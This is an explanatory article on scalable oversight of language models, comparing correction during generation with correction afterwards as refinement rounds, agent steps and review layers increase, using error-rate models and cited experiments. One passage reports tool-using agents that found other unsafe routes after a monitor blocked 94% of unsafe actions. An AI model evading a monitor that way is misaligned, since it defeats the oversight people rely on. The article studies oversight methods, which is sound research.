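# Correcting AI During Generation or Afterwards: How the Advantage Changes as Refinement Rounds Increase

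## What is being compared, and what depth means

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research on how a weaker overseer, human or AI, can supervise a system that is more capable than it is, or that produces more work than it can check directly. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues asked how to make good use of limited human oversight when training AI models, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focused instead on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The best-known proposal is debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains. Bowman and colleagues tested a much simpler method, letting people chat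 with an unreliable model while answering hard exam and reading questions. The pairs scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone. According to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody has documented a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production, so the evidence is mostly experimental.

Much of this work asks how well the overseer can judge, but it can also matter when the overseer acts. Suppose a language model is working through a forty-line calculation, and on line 3 it expands (x − 3)² as x² + 6x + 9. The middle term should be −6x, and every later line uses the wrong expression. The model whose work is overseen is the generator, and a model or person that comments on that work is a critic. The critic could stop the generator at line 3. This is in-loop oversight, which means checking and correcting the work before generation is finished, so that later work builds on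 the correction. Or the critic could read all forty lines and send the answer back with a comment. This is after-the-fact correction, which deals with a finished output or a completed run. An overseer whose job is to judge whether the work is correct, with or without comments, is a verifier.

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) built a real version of the line-3 critic in *Catch It Where It Happens*. Their verifier is an ordinary program that picks out equations as the model writes them, substitutes numbers for the symbols and compares the two sides. With x = 1, the faulty line above gives 4 on the left and 16 on the right. When the two sides disagree, the program deletes whatever the model has written after the bad line, adds a short note with the two values, and lets the model continue. Compared with unchecked generation, this raised accuracy on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems from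 62.4% to 68.0% for the largest of three models, and by 3.0 and 1.4 points for the other two. The study did not test having the program check the finished solution and send it back to the model, so it shows that checking during generation beat no checking, but not whether checking at the end would have done as well. The team could have tested this, since they ran the same detection rule over the finished unchecked answers, but they used it only to count how many it would have flagged.

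### Leverage and the in-loop gap

Let Q be a quality score, such as the percentage of correct answers, and let d be depth: how many times the process builds on its own earlier work. At each depth there are three scores to collect, one without oversight, one with in-loop oversight and one with after-the-fact correction. Leverage is the improvement that oversight brings over no oversight at a given depth:

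L_in(d) = Q_in(d) − Q_none(d)  and  L_after(d) = Q_after(d) − Q_none(d)

The in-loop gap compares the two kinds of oversight with each other, at the same depth:

G(d) = Q_in(d) − Q_after(d)

Since Q_none(d) appears in both leverages, it drops out when one subtracts them, and G(d) is just L_in(d) − L_after(d). So the gap carries no information about whether oversight is worth having at all, and leverage of one kind carries none about which kind is better. The two quantities can move in opposite directions, as in these invented scores:

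| Depth | No oversight | After-the-fact | In-loop | L_after | L_in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 68 | 70 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 62 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

Between depth 1 and depth 5, the leverage of in-loop oversight falls from 20 points to 12. The gap between in-loop oversight and after-the-fact correction still more than triples, because the leverage of after-the-fact correction falls faster. Someone who measured only in-loop leverage would miss this. If the two scores at depth 5 were instead 74 and 75, both leverages would have grown while the gap shrank to one point. Which pattern to expect depends on how errors spread and how often critics miss them, so a numerical model of repeated correction has to specify both.

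The "no oversight" score can mislead because correction often involves restarting the generator, and a restart can help by itself. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured this effect with AI agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps, here doing back-office work for a simulated online retailer. They took failed runs, restored the retailer's systems to their state before a randomly chosen step, replayed the agent's original action and let it continue. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Scoring critics by raw success after a restart would therefore credit even useless advice with rescuing more than a quarter of the failed runs. To account for this, Canale and Soulis subtract from every score the success rate of placebo runs, which are restarted at the same point without the correction.

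### Four things that depth can count

Researchers use depth, or words like it, for at least four different things.

The most familiar kind of depth is the number of refinement rounds, in which a model drafts, gets comments, revises, and repeats. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes a question-answering system for a scientific facility that could revise its answers up to five times. One round changed nearly every answer, but the score for how well the sources supported the claims moved only from about 0.89 to 0.91, which is within the noise. At four and five rounds, the score was lower, at 0.81 to 0.84. The experiment varied depth but not the timing of correction, so it provides no evidence about the in-loop gap.

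Agent steps are a second kind of depth. The agent acts, sees the result and acts again; the failed runs in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps. Depth can also mean layers of review, where the critic has its own critic. Bowman and colleagues describe a family of methods in which people supervise a model with help from a critique model, and supervise the critique model in the same way. The oversight gets deeper, though the generator's own work may remain a single paragraph. Finally, depth can count training generations, where one version of a model helps to make the next. In the training loop of *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026), each evaluated checkpoint (a saved version of the model) seeds the next iteration, together with a memory of which earlier attempts failed.

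A result about one of these may not hold for another, as the wrong sign on line 3 shows. In a draft, the error stays on the page, and any later round can rewrite line 3 and everything below it by generating more text. But if an agent uses the calculation to set a refund and pays the money out at step 40, rewriting line 3 after that changes nothing for the customer. With layers of review, the error matters only if the first critic misses it, and the second critic's chance of catching it depends on whether it reads the calculation or only the first critic's comment. If the faulty solution gets into the training data as a good example, the next model may learn the mistake, and fixing the original solution won't change that model. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) raises the same issue for successor systems, where evaluators need to track whether a correction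 reaches what the system has retained and derived from the error. So even strong evidence that the gap stays constant over five refinement rounds would be weak evidence about the gap over sixty agent steps.

The choice of unit also determines how to classify a critic who comments between the first and second drafts, after one draft is complete but before the whole process ends. Papers disagree about whether this is in-loop or post-hoc correction. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) sorts correction methods by timing and classes Self-Refine, in which one model repeatedly drafts, criticises and revises its own text, as post-hoc. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a very similar pipeline, which feeds the failures found by verification tools into the next pass of code generation, but presents it as closing the loop, in contrast to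 post-hoc checking. Pan and colleagues also count sampling many complete solutions and picking the best as generation-time correction, although the critic never sees unfinished work. *STRIDE* (2026) is another kind of hybrid, in which a verifier checks a whole solution, finds the first faulty step and restarts generation from that point.

If depth counts refinement rounds, the finished work is the output of the last round. A critic who steps in between rounds is then in-loop, and an after-the-fact critic waits until all the rounds are over. If depth counts lines within one draft, the critic between rounds is after-the-fact. Either definition is fine, but the gap between Q_in and Q_after is meaningless if each uses a different one.

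### What each overseer can see

The two critics of the forty-line calculation act at different times and with different information. The critic at line 3 has only the first three lines, while the critic at the end has all forty and the final answer, which it may be able to check by substituting it back into the problem. In some experiments, the later critic is also told from the start that the answer is wrong.

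Information access is what the overseer can see: the output, the working, the tool results, reference answers, or whether the run failed. Mechanism is when and how the overseer acts, given the same information. The main confound in comparing correction during generation with correction afterwards is that the raw gap between them usually reflects both information access and mechanism.

*ReplayRCA* makes the problem unusually easy to see because it tests the same models in both roles. After the fact, a model receives the complete run, is told that it failed, and may replace any one action. As a live supervisor, it sees only the run so far, doesn't know how the run will end, and may step in only before an irreversible action such as a refund or an e-mail. Of the four models that Canale and Soulis tested both ways, only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a detectable difference, doing 14.5 points worse live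 on the same failing runs. Timing could explain that gap, but it could equally be due to the live supervisor not seeing the rest of the run or not knowing that it failed.

Some notation helps to pull these apart. Write Q(mechanism, information) for the score under each combination. The raw gap is then

Q(in, partial) − Q(after, full) = [Q(in, partial) − Q(after, partial)] + [Q(after, partial) − Q(after, full)]

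The first bracket is the effect of mechanism and the second is the effect of information. Both include Q(after, partial), which the raw comparison does not contain. In the running example, this would be the score of a critic who judges line 3 from the first three lines alone, but whose comment reaches the generator only after all forty lines are written. Suppose the in-loop critic scores 62, the late critic with the full view scores 60, and the late critic with the partial view scores 52. Acting early then adds 10 points and seeing less subtracts 8, leaving a raw gap of 2 points that makes timing look much less important than it is. A factorial design measures Q(after, partial) because it varies information and mechanism separately.

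The confound is worse for some errors than for others. The program that Elimelech and colleagues wrote judges each equation by itself, without the problem statement or the preceding lines. It will therefore miss a misread question, or a sound calculation from a false premise, whenever it runs. But its judgement of line 3 would also be the same during generation and afterwards, so a late version of it would allow a nearly clean test of mechanism. For other errors, access may explain most of the difference. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) argues that many defects, such as a spreadsheet formula that evaluates differently from how it reads, can't be detected by the process that made them and show up only when a system re-reads the result by an independent route. An in-loop overseer without such a route will miss these defects even if it checks early.

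### Why early correction might win, and why late correction might

The usual argument for correcting early is that errors spread. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a recursion in which the error after each step equals the previous error times a factor, plus any new error the step adds. With a factor of 1.2 and no new errors, an error of size 1 grows to about 6 in ten steps. With a factor of 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.1, so correcting it at the start gains very little. Even if errors spread, then, whether the advantage of early correction grows with depth depends on the factor. The paper offers the recursion as an aid to analysis and does not measure it, and the "size" of an error in a line of algebra has no obvious definition.

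Acting as soon as an error appears may also be too late. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) describes a system that checks code while a model translates it from one programming language to another. In one example, a statement uses up a piece of text that a later statement still needs. The fix is to pass a copy in the earlier statement, so a system has to discard more than the last statement to repair the fault.

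Some work, however, can only be judged whole. Pan and colleagues give the example of a summary, which nobody can assess accurately until it is complete. *FactCorrector* (2026) likewise states that the success of correction during generation depends on how well the critic judges partial output, and that post-hoc critics give richer and more varied feedback. A supervisor who steps in mid-run will also sometimes derail a run that would have succeeded. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) estimates that for this reason even perfect prediction of failures would gain at most 4 to 8 points, and reports that choosing among finished runs works better when interruptions would derail more runs than they rescue. False alarms should do more harm as depth increases. If a critic wrongly interrupts 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, about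 40% of flawless fifty-step runs will be interrupted at least once.

Good individual steps also do not always add up to a good run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of safety methods for agents by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment with agents that use tools to carry out transactions. A monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review calls for independent replication.

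Long tasks do not necessarily favour the late critic, though. Pan and colleagues point out that length makes a finished output harder to assess, and that judging it as a whole does not show where the error is. A critic that can see all four thousand lines of an output may well still miss one wrong sign, which would increase the gap again at large depths.

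## Mathematical models of repeated correction

The simplest model of error accumulation treats a piece of work as a chain of n steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability p, so the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. If an AI gets each line of a 40-line calculation right 99% of the time, it will get all 40 right about 67% of the time. For a 400-line calculation, this drops to about 2%.

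Now add a critic that checks every line, and suppose it catches and repairs half of the wrong lines without damaging any sound ones. The error rate per line falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of success becomes 0.995^n:

| Lines | No oversight | Check on every line | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 82% | 15 points |
| 140 | 24% | 50% | 25 points |
| 400 | 2% | 13% | 12 points |

The critic is equally good at every line, but its benefit rises and then falls as the calculation gets longer. A short calculation has little to repair, and in a very long one most attempts still fail even though the critic halves the error rate. If the critic introduced errors into more than about one correct line in 200, it would be worse than no critic.

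The formula doesn't include the time of the check, so it doesn't favor checking early. A critic who checks all forty lines after the last one is written, with the same rates of detection and repair, also ends up at 0.995^40. If the steps are independent, fixing line 3 late does no harm, because no other line depends on it. The in-loop gap in this model is therefore zero at every depth. Any real gap has to come from dependence between steps, or from a difference in which errors the two critics catch and which correct steps they break.

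In algebra, later lines usually depend on earlier ones, so a critic who catches an error in line 3 at the end must have the 37 lines after it rewritten. With p = 0.99 for each line, about 31% of those rewrites will contain a new error, and a critic with only one pass won't check for it. In a 400-line calculation, the figure is 98%. An in-loop critic would have checked these lines as the model wrote them.

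Errors can also share a cause. If the model misreads the question, all forty lines may be wrong together. An average accuracy of 99% per line could then mean that 99% of calculations are flawless and 1% are wrong throughout, whereas with independent errors only 67% would be flawless. Checking each line by itself does not correct the misreading. Cai and colleagues point out that drawing more samples can also leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

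The recursion for spreading errors says more about timing once each step also adds some error of its own. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026), which analyses learned steps that imitate a finer computation, derives it as an upper bound:

e_{j+1} ≤ ε + L·e_j

Here ε is the most error that one step can add, and L is the factor by which a step can multiply the error from earlier steps. If ε = 1, L = 1.2 and the bound is exact, the error after ten steps is about 26.

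A critic that removes half of each new error cuts the accumulated error to 13, but so does a critic that waits until the end and removes half of the total. Early correction does better only if the critic also removes half of the inherited error at every step. Inherited error is then multiplied by 0.6 at each step instead of 1.2, and the total levels off at 1.25 however long the chain gets. The equation checker of Elimelech and colleagues couldn't remove inherited error this way, because it judges each equation by itself. In this model, the advantage of early correction therefore grows with depth if the in-loop critic can recognise errors left by earlier steps, and otherwise there may be no advantage.

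Even this is optimistic about the generator. *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* notes that the limit on new error must hold at the states the system reaches, not just along the correct path. A model that gets 1% of lines wrong when the earlier lines are correct may get far more wrong after a mistake.

### An identity for one round of correction

The chain model uses a single number for how good the critic is. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, split this number into parts that they could measure. Their verifier is a program that extracts factual claims, such as a molecular formula, from a model's answer and checks them against chemical databases. When a claim fails, the program gives the model the database value and has it regenerate the claim. The team ran this on four models and 528 prompts. To describe the effect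 on one type of claim, they define five rates:

- e0 is the share of claims that are wrong before correction.
- r_d, the detection recall, is the share of wrong claims that the verifier flags.
- r_p, the repair success, is the share of flagged wrong claims that become correct when the model regenerates them.
- φ, the false-positive rate, is the share of correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake.
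- ρ, the break rate, is the share of mistakenly flagged claims that become wrong when the model regenerates them.

A wrong claim stays wrong unless the verifier flags it and the model repairs it, which happens with probability r_d r_p. Wrong claims therefore contribute e0(1 − r_d r_p) to the error rate after correction. A correct claim becomes wrong only if the verifier flags it and the regeneration breaks it, which happens with probability φρ, so correct claims contribute (1 − e0)φρ. A claim has no other way to end up wrong, which gives

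e1 = e0(1 − r_d r_p) + (1 − e0)φρ

For molecular formulas, Polat and colleagues measured an initial error rate of e0 = 0.22, a detection rate of r_d = 0.82 and a repair rate of r_p = 0.97, and treated breakage as negligible. At these rates, 220 of 1,000 formulas start out wrong, the verifier flags about 180 of them, and the model repairs about 175. That leaves about 45 wrong, a predicted error rate of 4.5%, compared with an observed 4%.

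The paper calls detection the bottleneck because detection varied much more between types of claim than repair did. Repair succeeded 80% to 97% of the time. During the correction loop, the verifier caught 82% of errors in formulas but only 19% of errors in formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The error rate for formation energies fell only from 31% to 24%. The clearest case is Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that got 59% of its formation energies wrong. The verifier caught none of 57 such errors during the correction runs, and the model showed no detectable improvement.

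Repair was easy, though, because the verifier supplies the right answer. The team also added a second detector, which flagged values when repeated samples from the model disagreed. Recall on formation energies rose from 19% to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The second detector had no database value to supply, and only 46% of the answers it flagged were correct after regeneration. It also flagged 94% of the formation energies that Claude Sonnet 5 had got right. A critic that writes comments will usually give the generator more information than a flag but less than the full answer, so detection may not be its main limitation.

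The identity is exact only if unflagged claims stay the same, and the experiment didn't quite meet this condition because the uncorrected and corrected answers came from separate runs. At baseline, 116 formation energies were wrong. With a recall of 19%, the verifier could have flagged about 22 of them, but 45 went from wrong to right, and 18 others went from right to wrong. Presumably many of these changes came from the model answering differently the second time, and a placebo run would have shown how many. Flags account for nearly all of the change in formulas, so the close match there is a fairly easy test of the identity.

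In the study, the same verifier caught 92% of wrong formulas and 31% of wrong formation energies in saved text from finished answers, but 82% and 19% during correction runs. Polat and colleagues attribute the drop partly to variation between runs, since the model has to state the wrong claim again before the verifier can flag it. They did not vary when the check happens and had no condition that corrected finished answers, so the figures measure detection and cannot show whether correction works better during generation or afterwards. They warn against assuming that an in-loop critic catches more errors.

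### Repeating the round

Polat and colleagues apply their identity to a single round. One can extend it by using the error rate after each round as the starting point for the next. Write a = r_d r_p for the share of wrong answers that a round repairs, and b = φρ for the share of correct answers that it breaks, and assume for now that both stay the same:

e_{t+1} = e_t(1 − a) + (1 − e_t)b

The error rate stops falling when repairs and breakages balance, so that e·a = (1 − e)·b. Solving for e gives a floor:

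e* = b/(a + b) = φρ/(r_d r_p + φρ)

The gap between the error rate and its floor e* shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b in each round, so e_t = e* + (1 − a − b)^t (e0 − e*). The starting error rate e0 affects the size of the gap but not the final error rate.

The floor exists because successful correction leaves more correct answers for later rounds to break. Reitich (2026) makes the same point about single rounds in *Correction and Corruption*. A round helps only if its repair rate exceeds its break rate multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy before the round. This multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A critic with the same repair and break rates can therefore help a less accurate model but harm a more accurate one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) raises this as a particular concern for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

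In this invented example, depth is the number of refinement rounds. The in-loop critic acts while the model is writing each new version, and the after-the-fact critic acts once each version is complete. Initially, 30% of the answers are wrong. The model repairs 60% of the errors that a critic flags, and each round makes 1% of the correct answers wrong. The in-loop critic detects 50% of the errors and the after-the-fact critic detects 30%, so a, the share of wrong answers repaired each round, is 0.30 for the in-loop critic and 0.18 for the after-the-fact critic.

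| Rounds | Error, in-loop | Error, after-the-fact | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7% | 25.3% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 9.3% | 15.9% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 |
| Limit | 3.2% | 5.3% | 2.0 |

The advantage of in-loop oversight first grows and then shrinks as rounds increase. The in-loop critic clears errors faster, so it pulls ahead at first. Once it has few removable errors left, the slower critic catches up, and the gap narrows to the difference between their error floors. For the same process, a test of one and four rounds would therefore show the advantage growing, while a test of four and ten would show it shrinking. If the error rate without oversight stays at 30%, the leverage of both critics rises throughout.

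The gap can also change sign. An in-loop critic has more chances to interrupt sound work, so it may break more correct answers. If it breaks 3% of them per round instead of 1%, with everything else unchanged, it still leads by 2.2 points after one round and 2.6 after four, but it is behind from the eighth round on and trails by 3.8 points in the limit. This small difference in false alarms hardly shows in a one-round experiment, but it determines which method leads after many rounds.

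These results depend on which critic detects more errors. The example assumes that the in-loop critic does, but Polat and colleagues report higher recall for the post-hoc critic. Swapping the two detection rates in the example makes every gap in the table negative.

### Errors that no round can reach

The iterated model gives the critic a fresh chance at every error in every round. If the critic misses an error with probability 0.5 each time, it misses that error in all of four rounds with probability about 0.06. This assumption is reasonable if the critic misses errors at random, but it often misses them for a reason that still applies in the next round. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Polat and colleagues tested separately, got half of its molecular formulas wrong, and the verifier caught almost none of these errors. The model wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the verifier couldn't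 read, so running the verifier again on the same text would not have helped.

Suppose that neither critic can ever detect one third of the initial errors, so 10% of all answers have undetectable errors. The average detection rates stay at 0.5 and 0.3 if the rates for the other initial errors rise to 0.75 and 0.45. Any newly introduced errors can also be detected at these higher rates. After one round, the error rates are still 21.7% and 25.3%, but the floors rise from 3.2% and 5.3% to 12.0% and 13.2%. The limiting gap between the critics narrows from 2.0 percentage points to 1.3.

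The critics may also be blind to different things. A critic who sees only the first three lines can miss a misreading of the question that is obvious from the final answer. So in a further version, the hidden third is invisible to the in-loop critic only, and the after-the-fact critic detects 30% of all errors, as in the original example. The gaps in points are:

| Rounds | No hidden errors | Hidden from both | Hidden from in-loop only |
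|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.8 | −3.7 |
| Limit | 2.0 | 1.3 | −6.7 |

A one-round experiment could not distinguish these three cases, although they lead to quite different results after many rounds. Those results depend on whether the critic can detect each kind of error at all and how often it makes correct work wrong. The average detection rate in the first round is weak evidence of either.

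In practice, a checker's blind spots can be large. Polat and colleagues gave the models 52 tasks in which the answer depends on a checkable fact, such as computing a molar mass from a formula. Checking only the facts fixed 28% of the errors that had carried over into final answers, because the program did not check the arithmetic that followed. It also broke 8% of the answers that had been correct, and overall accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a difference within the noise. Adding a check on the computed quantity itself made a class of hidden errors visible, in the mathematical model's terms, and raised accuracy to 90%.

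### Fitting the models to data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same recurrence for a model that reconsiders its own answer over several rounds, without an outside critic. They use the probability CL that a correct answer stays correct, and the probability CS that a wrong one becomes correct. Accuracy after t rounds is

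Acc_t = Upp − α^t(Upp − Acc_0), where Upp = CS/(1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS

Replacing CS with a and 1 − CL with b turns this into the iterated identity, where Upp is one minus the floor and α is 1 − a − b. Reitich mentions that Liu and Meng (2026) independently used the same two rates in a two-state Markov model, in which the next state depends only on the current one.

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from a single round, predicted the accuracy curve, and compared it with five actual rounds. They judged the match from plots, in which the curves lie close together. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, both rates stayed nearly constant across rounds, and accuracy reached the same level whether the experimenters had set it to 0% or 100% at the start. The formula also covers cases where correction lowers accuracy. When the prompt was "Are you sure?", the same model's accuracy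 on school maths problems fell towards a limit below its starting point.

This is decent evidence for constant rates in that setting, because a large share of hidden errors would have made the real curve flatten earlier than predicted. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, the usual prompt only repeated the question, and the team tested only some of the planned combinations of eight models and eight datasets. The paper also derives that accuracy reaches 100% if a perfect verifier keeps every correct answer from being changed. This result assumes that every wrong answer has some chance of being corrected in each round, which is not true of hidden errors.

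A constant correction rate fits other data less well. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model corrected 20% of its errors in the first round and then stalled. At a constant rate, it would have corrected 49% by the third. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving, to 68% and 61%. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer but harder errors. Calculation mistakes, which a model can often fix by looking again, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. Three models are too few to support the hypothesis, but the DeepSeek curve has the shape that hidden errors would produce.

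The break rate may also change. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models were much more likely to break correct answers in later iterations, and eventually broke more answers than they fixed. The paper groups problems by the round in which the model accepted its answer, so the increase may reflect later groups containing problems on which the model is less reliable. Either way, the first-round break rate would be too low an estimate for the fifth round.

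Reitich measured how much such a change in the mix of problems can affect predictions. In his experiment, one model solved arithmetic problems at five levels of nesting after reading another model's worked solutions. When all levels were equally common, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy on new problems to within 0.8 points on average. When he reweighted the results so that only one level counted, the average prediction error rose to 7.1 points. With separate rates for each level, it was 3.8 points. Repeated correction itself changes the mix, because easy errors tend to be corrected first.

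The rates also depend on what information the model receives. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. Given the same programs and instructions plus a helper text from another model, it broke 100. Two oversight methods that act at the same moment can therefore have different floors if they give the model different information.

These rates often can't be estimated from published results. Reitich gives the example of GPT-4, which solved 191 of 200 maths problems but had only 183 correct after one round of self-correction. It may have broken eight correct answers and repaired none of the nine wrong ones, or broken 17 and repaired all nine. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each answer before and after the round. A plateau in accuracy is also ambiguous, because constant rates and hidden errors both produce plateaus but imply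 different remedies. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accuracy generally levels off after one or two rounds, and *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) takes similar curves over five to ten rounds as a sign of guaranteed convergence.

*CyberCorrect* (2026) models self-correction as a feedback control loop. A detector estimates the type, severity and location of an error, and a controller writes a repair prompt to match. A wrong sign and a misread question can therefore have different chances of repair, which a model with only the states "correct" and "wrong" can't represent. However, the detector works without a reference answer, so an error it doesn't recognise gets no repair prompt.

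### An evaluator that runs for several steps

So far each critic has had fixed rates, but a critic that is itself a model may judge better or worse depending on how long it computes. *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, a paper by Behzadian, Daley and colleagues from a workshop at the 2026 machine learning conference ICLR, analyses this for small, simple neural networks that solve a puzzle by repeatedly editing a candidate solution. Before each edit, an internal evaluator updates a list of numbers, z, n times in a row, then uses the final z to estimate how promising the candidate is. Depth here means n, the number of updates the evaluator makes before each edit.

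The analysis rests on a contraction condition. One update must bring any two values of z closer together, shrinking the distance between them to at most L_z times what it was, with L_z below 1. If L_z = 0.9, two values that start 10 apart are at most 9 apart after one update and about 1.9 apart after 16. Repeated updates then converge on a single z, wherever they started. Under this condition, the evaluator's error after n steps is at most

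ε_res/(1 − γ^K) + L_V · C_z · L_z^n/(1 − L_z)

The first term bounds the error that would remain if the evaluator ran forever. In it, ε_res is the difference between the fully converged estimate for a candidate and the rewards over the next K edits plus the discounted estimate at the end of them. For a perfect evaluator, ε_res would be zero. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and K = 10, the division in this term makes ε_res about ten times larger.

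The second term is the error added by stopping after n steps. C_z is the largest change the first update can make, and L_V is how sensitive the estimate is to changes in z. At L_z = 0.9, going from 2 steps to 16 cuts this term by a factor of 4.4 but doesn't change the first term. This bound therefore also has a floor that more internal computation doesn't lower.

A further result limits the damage from a poor evaluator. If the system mixes its old policy for choosing edits with the one the evaluator favours, giving the new policy a weight of α, the evaluator's error is multiplied by α in the guarantee. A weight of 0.1 therefore reduces its effect there tenfold. This holds exactly only if the estimated advantages of the possible edits average to zero under the old policy, a condition that Behzadian and colleagues say their experiments meet only approximately.

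In the Sudoku experiments, the team trained evaluators with two internal steps and then ran them with up to 16. At 16 steps, enforcing contraction cut the drift in the estimates from 0.156 to 0.038, though a separate limit on the size of z had a larger effect. On easy 4×4 puzzles, the system solved 90.7% with contraction and 93.3% without, a difference too small to be conclusive with three training runs each. On full 9×9 puzzles, it solved 4%. Stable estimates can still be wrong, and the team did not measure ε_res or L_V, so the bound shows which quantities matter but not how large the actual error is.

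Applying this to a language model that revises text would be a stretch. Behzadian and colleagues enforce contraction by limiting the layers that update z, and they extend their claims only to systems with a similar inner loop. Cai and colleagues note that the results they review for language models do not establish that errors shrink overall. Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar, in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, warn that Tiny Recursive Models can't simply replace standard models, which predict text in order. Even for Tiny Recursive Models, the step count can overstate effective depth, because *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator* reports that not every recursive step contributes to it.

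Accuracy can also level off without a language model's answers converging. At the in-loop floor of 3.2% in the first worked example, the process still makes about 1% of all answers wrong in every round and corrects just as many. The Sudoku evaluator always runs before each edit, so the bound doesn't cover an evaluator that runs only after the puzzle is finished.

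## Adding layers of review: critics of critics, nested overseers and debate

Running the same critic for more rounds doesn't fix errors the critic can't recognise. An alternative is to add more reviewers. Someone who can't check a long proof may still manage to judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. In this kind of oversight, depth is the number of layers of review between the human and the generator's work. Each layer could make the human's task easier, but it also adds a reviewer that can be wrong.

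### Critics of critics

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, start from the common observation that checking an answer is easier than producing one. They propose that judging a critique is likewise easier than writing one, and that the same holds at every higher level. Judging a critique of a difficult proof, for example, should be easier because the critique has already identified the steps that matter.

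In their experiments, someone answers a multiple-choice question and explains the answer. A critic reads two such answers, then answers the question too, with reasons. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two critiques of them, and a third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques. Critics at every level answer the original question, and the team scored all the answers against the official one.

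The first set of experiments had people reviewing people. The team recruited 32 graduates and gave them five tasks of 64 questions each, with up to 20 minutes per question. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Task | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Best vote at equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| School maths | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
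| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

The last column controls for effort. A second-level critique takes about five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgement. The same effort would allow a majority vote among five separate answers or three critiques, and the column gives the better of these two results. Second-level critics beat single critics on every task, by 1.6 to 8.1 points, but they beat the better vote by only 0 to 4 points. One question is worth 1.6 points, so the largest advantage over voting is two or three questions.

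The human critics improved on what they had read. In maths, they scored 90.6%, while a simple vote over the same answers and critiques would have scored 81.3%. Wen and colleagues also tried a third level in English reading and maths, where accuracy rose again, to 67.2% and 93.8%. The best votes at equal effort scored 63.3% and 91.2%. The study did not test a fourth level, so it doesn't show where the gains from human critics would end.

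It is harder to tell whether judging a critique is easier than writing one. Second-level critics were more confident than first-level critics on four tasks and equally confident on the fifth, and they were faster on four of the five. But they read the critiques in addition to everything the first-level critics had read. Higher accuracy could come from this extra information even if the task were no easier. The scores also measure whether critics answered the question correctly, not whether they judged the critiques correctly.

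The setting closest to scalable oversight had people reviewing a model on questions that it answers better than they do. Wen and colleagues used harder maths questions and a reading test for university students of English. Two versions of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, wrote the answers and the lower-level critiques, and a person gave only the final judgement. The percentages of correct answers were:

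| Task and model | Model's answer | Person alone | Person reading answers | Person also reading critiques | Person also reading second-level critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 46.1 | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Maths, 72B | 63.3 | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7B | 52.3 | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72B | 65.6 | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

Leverage here is the person's final accuracy minus the accuracy of the model's answer. In three of the four settings, leverage grew when the model added critiques and shrank when the model added second-level critiques. For English with the smaller model, it went from 7 points to 15 and then to 12. For English with the larger model, it shrank and then grew. The drops in the other three settings were only 1.6 to 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

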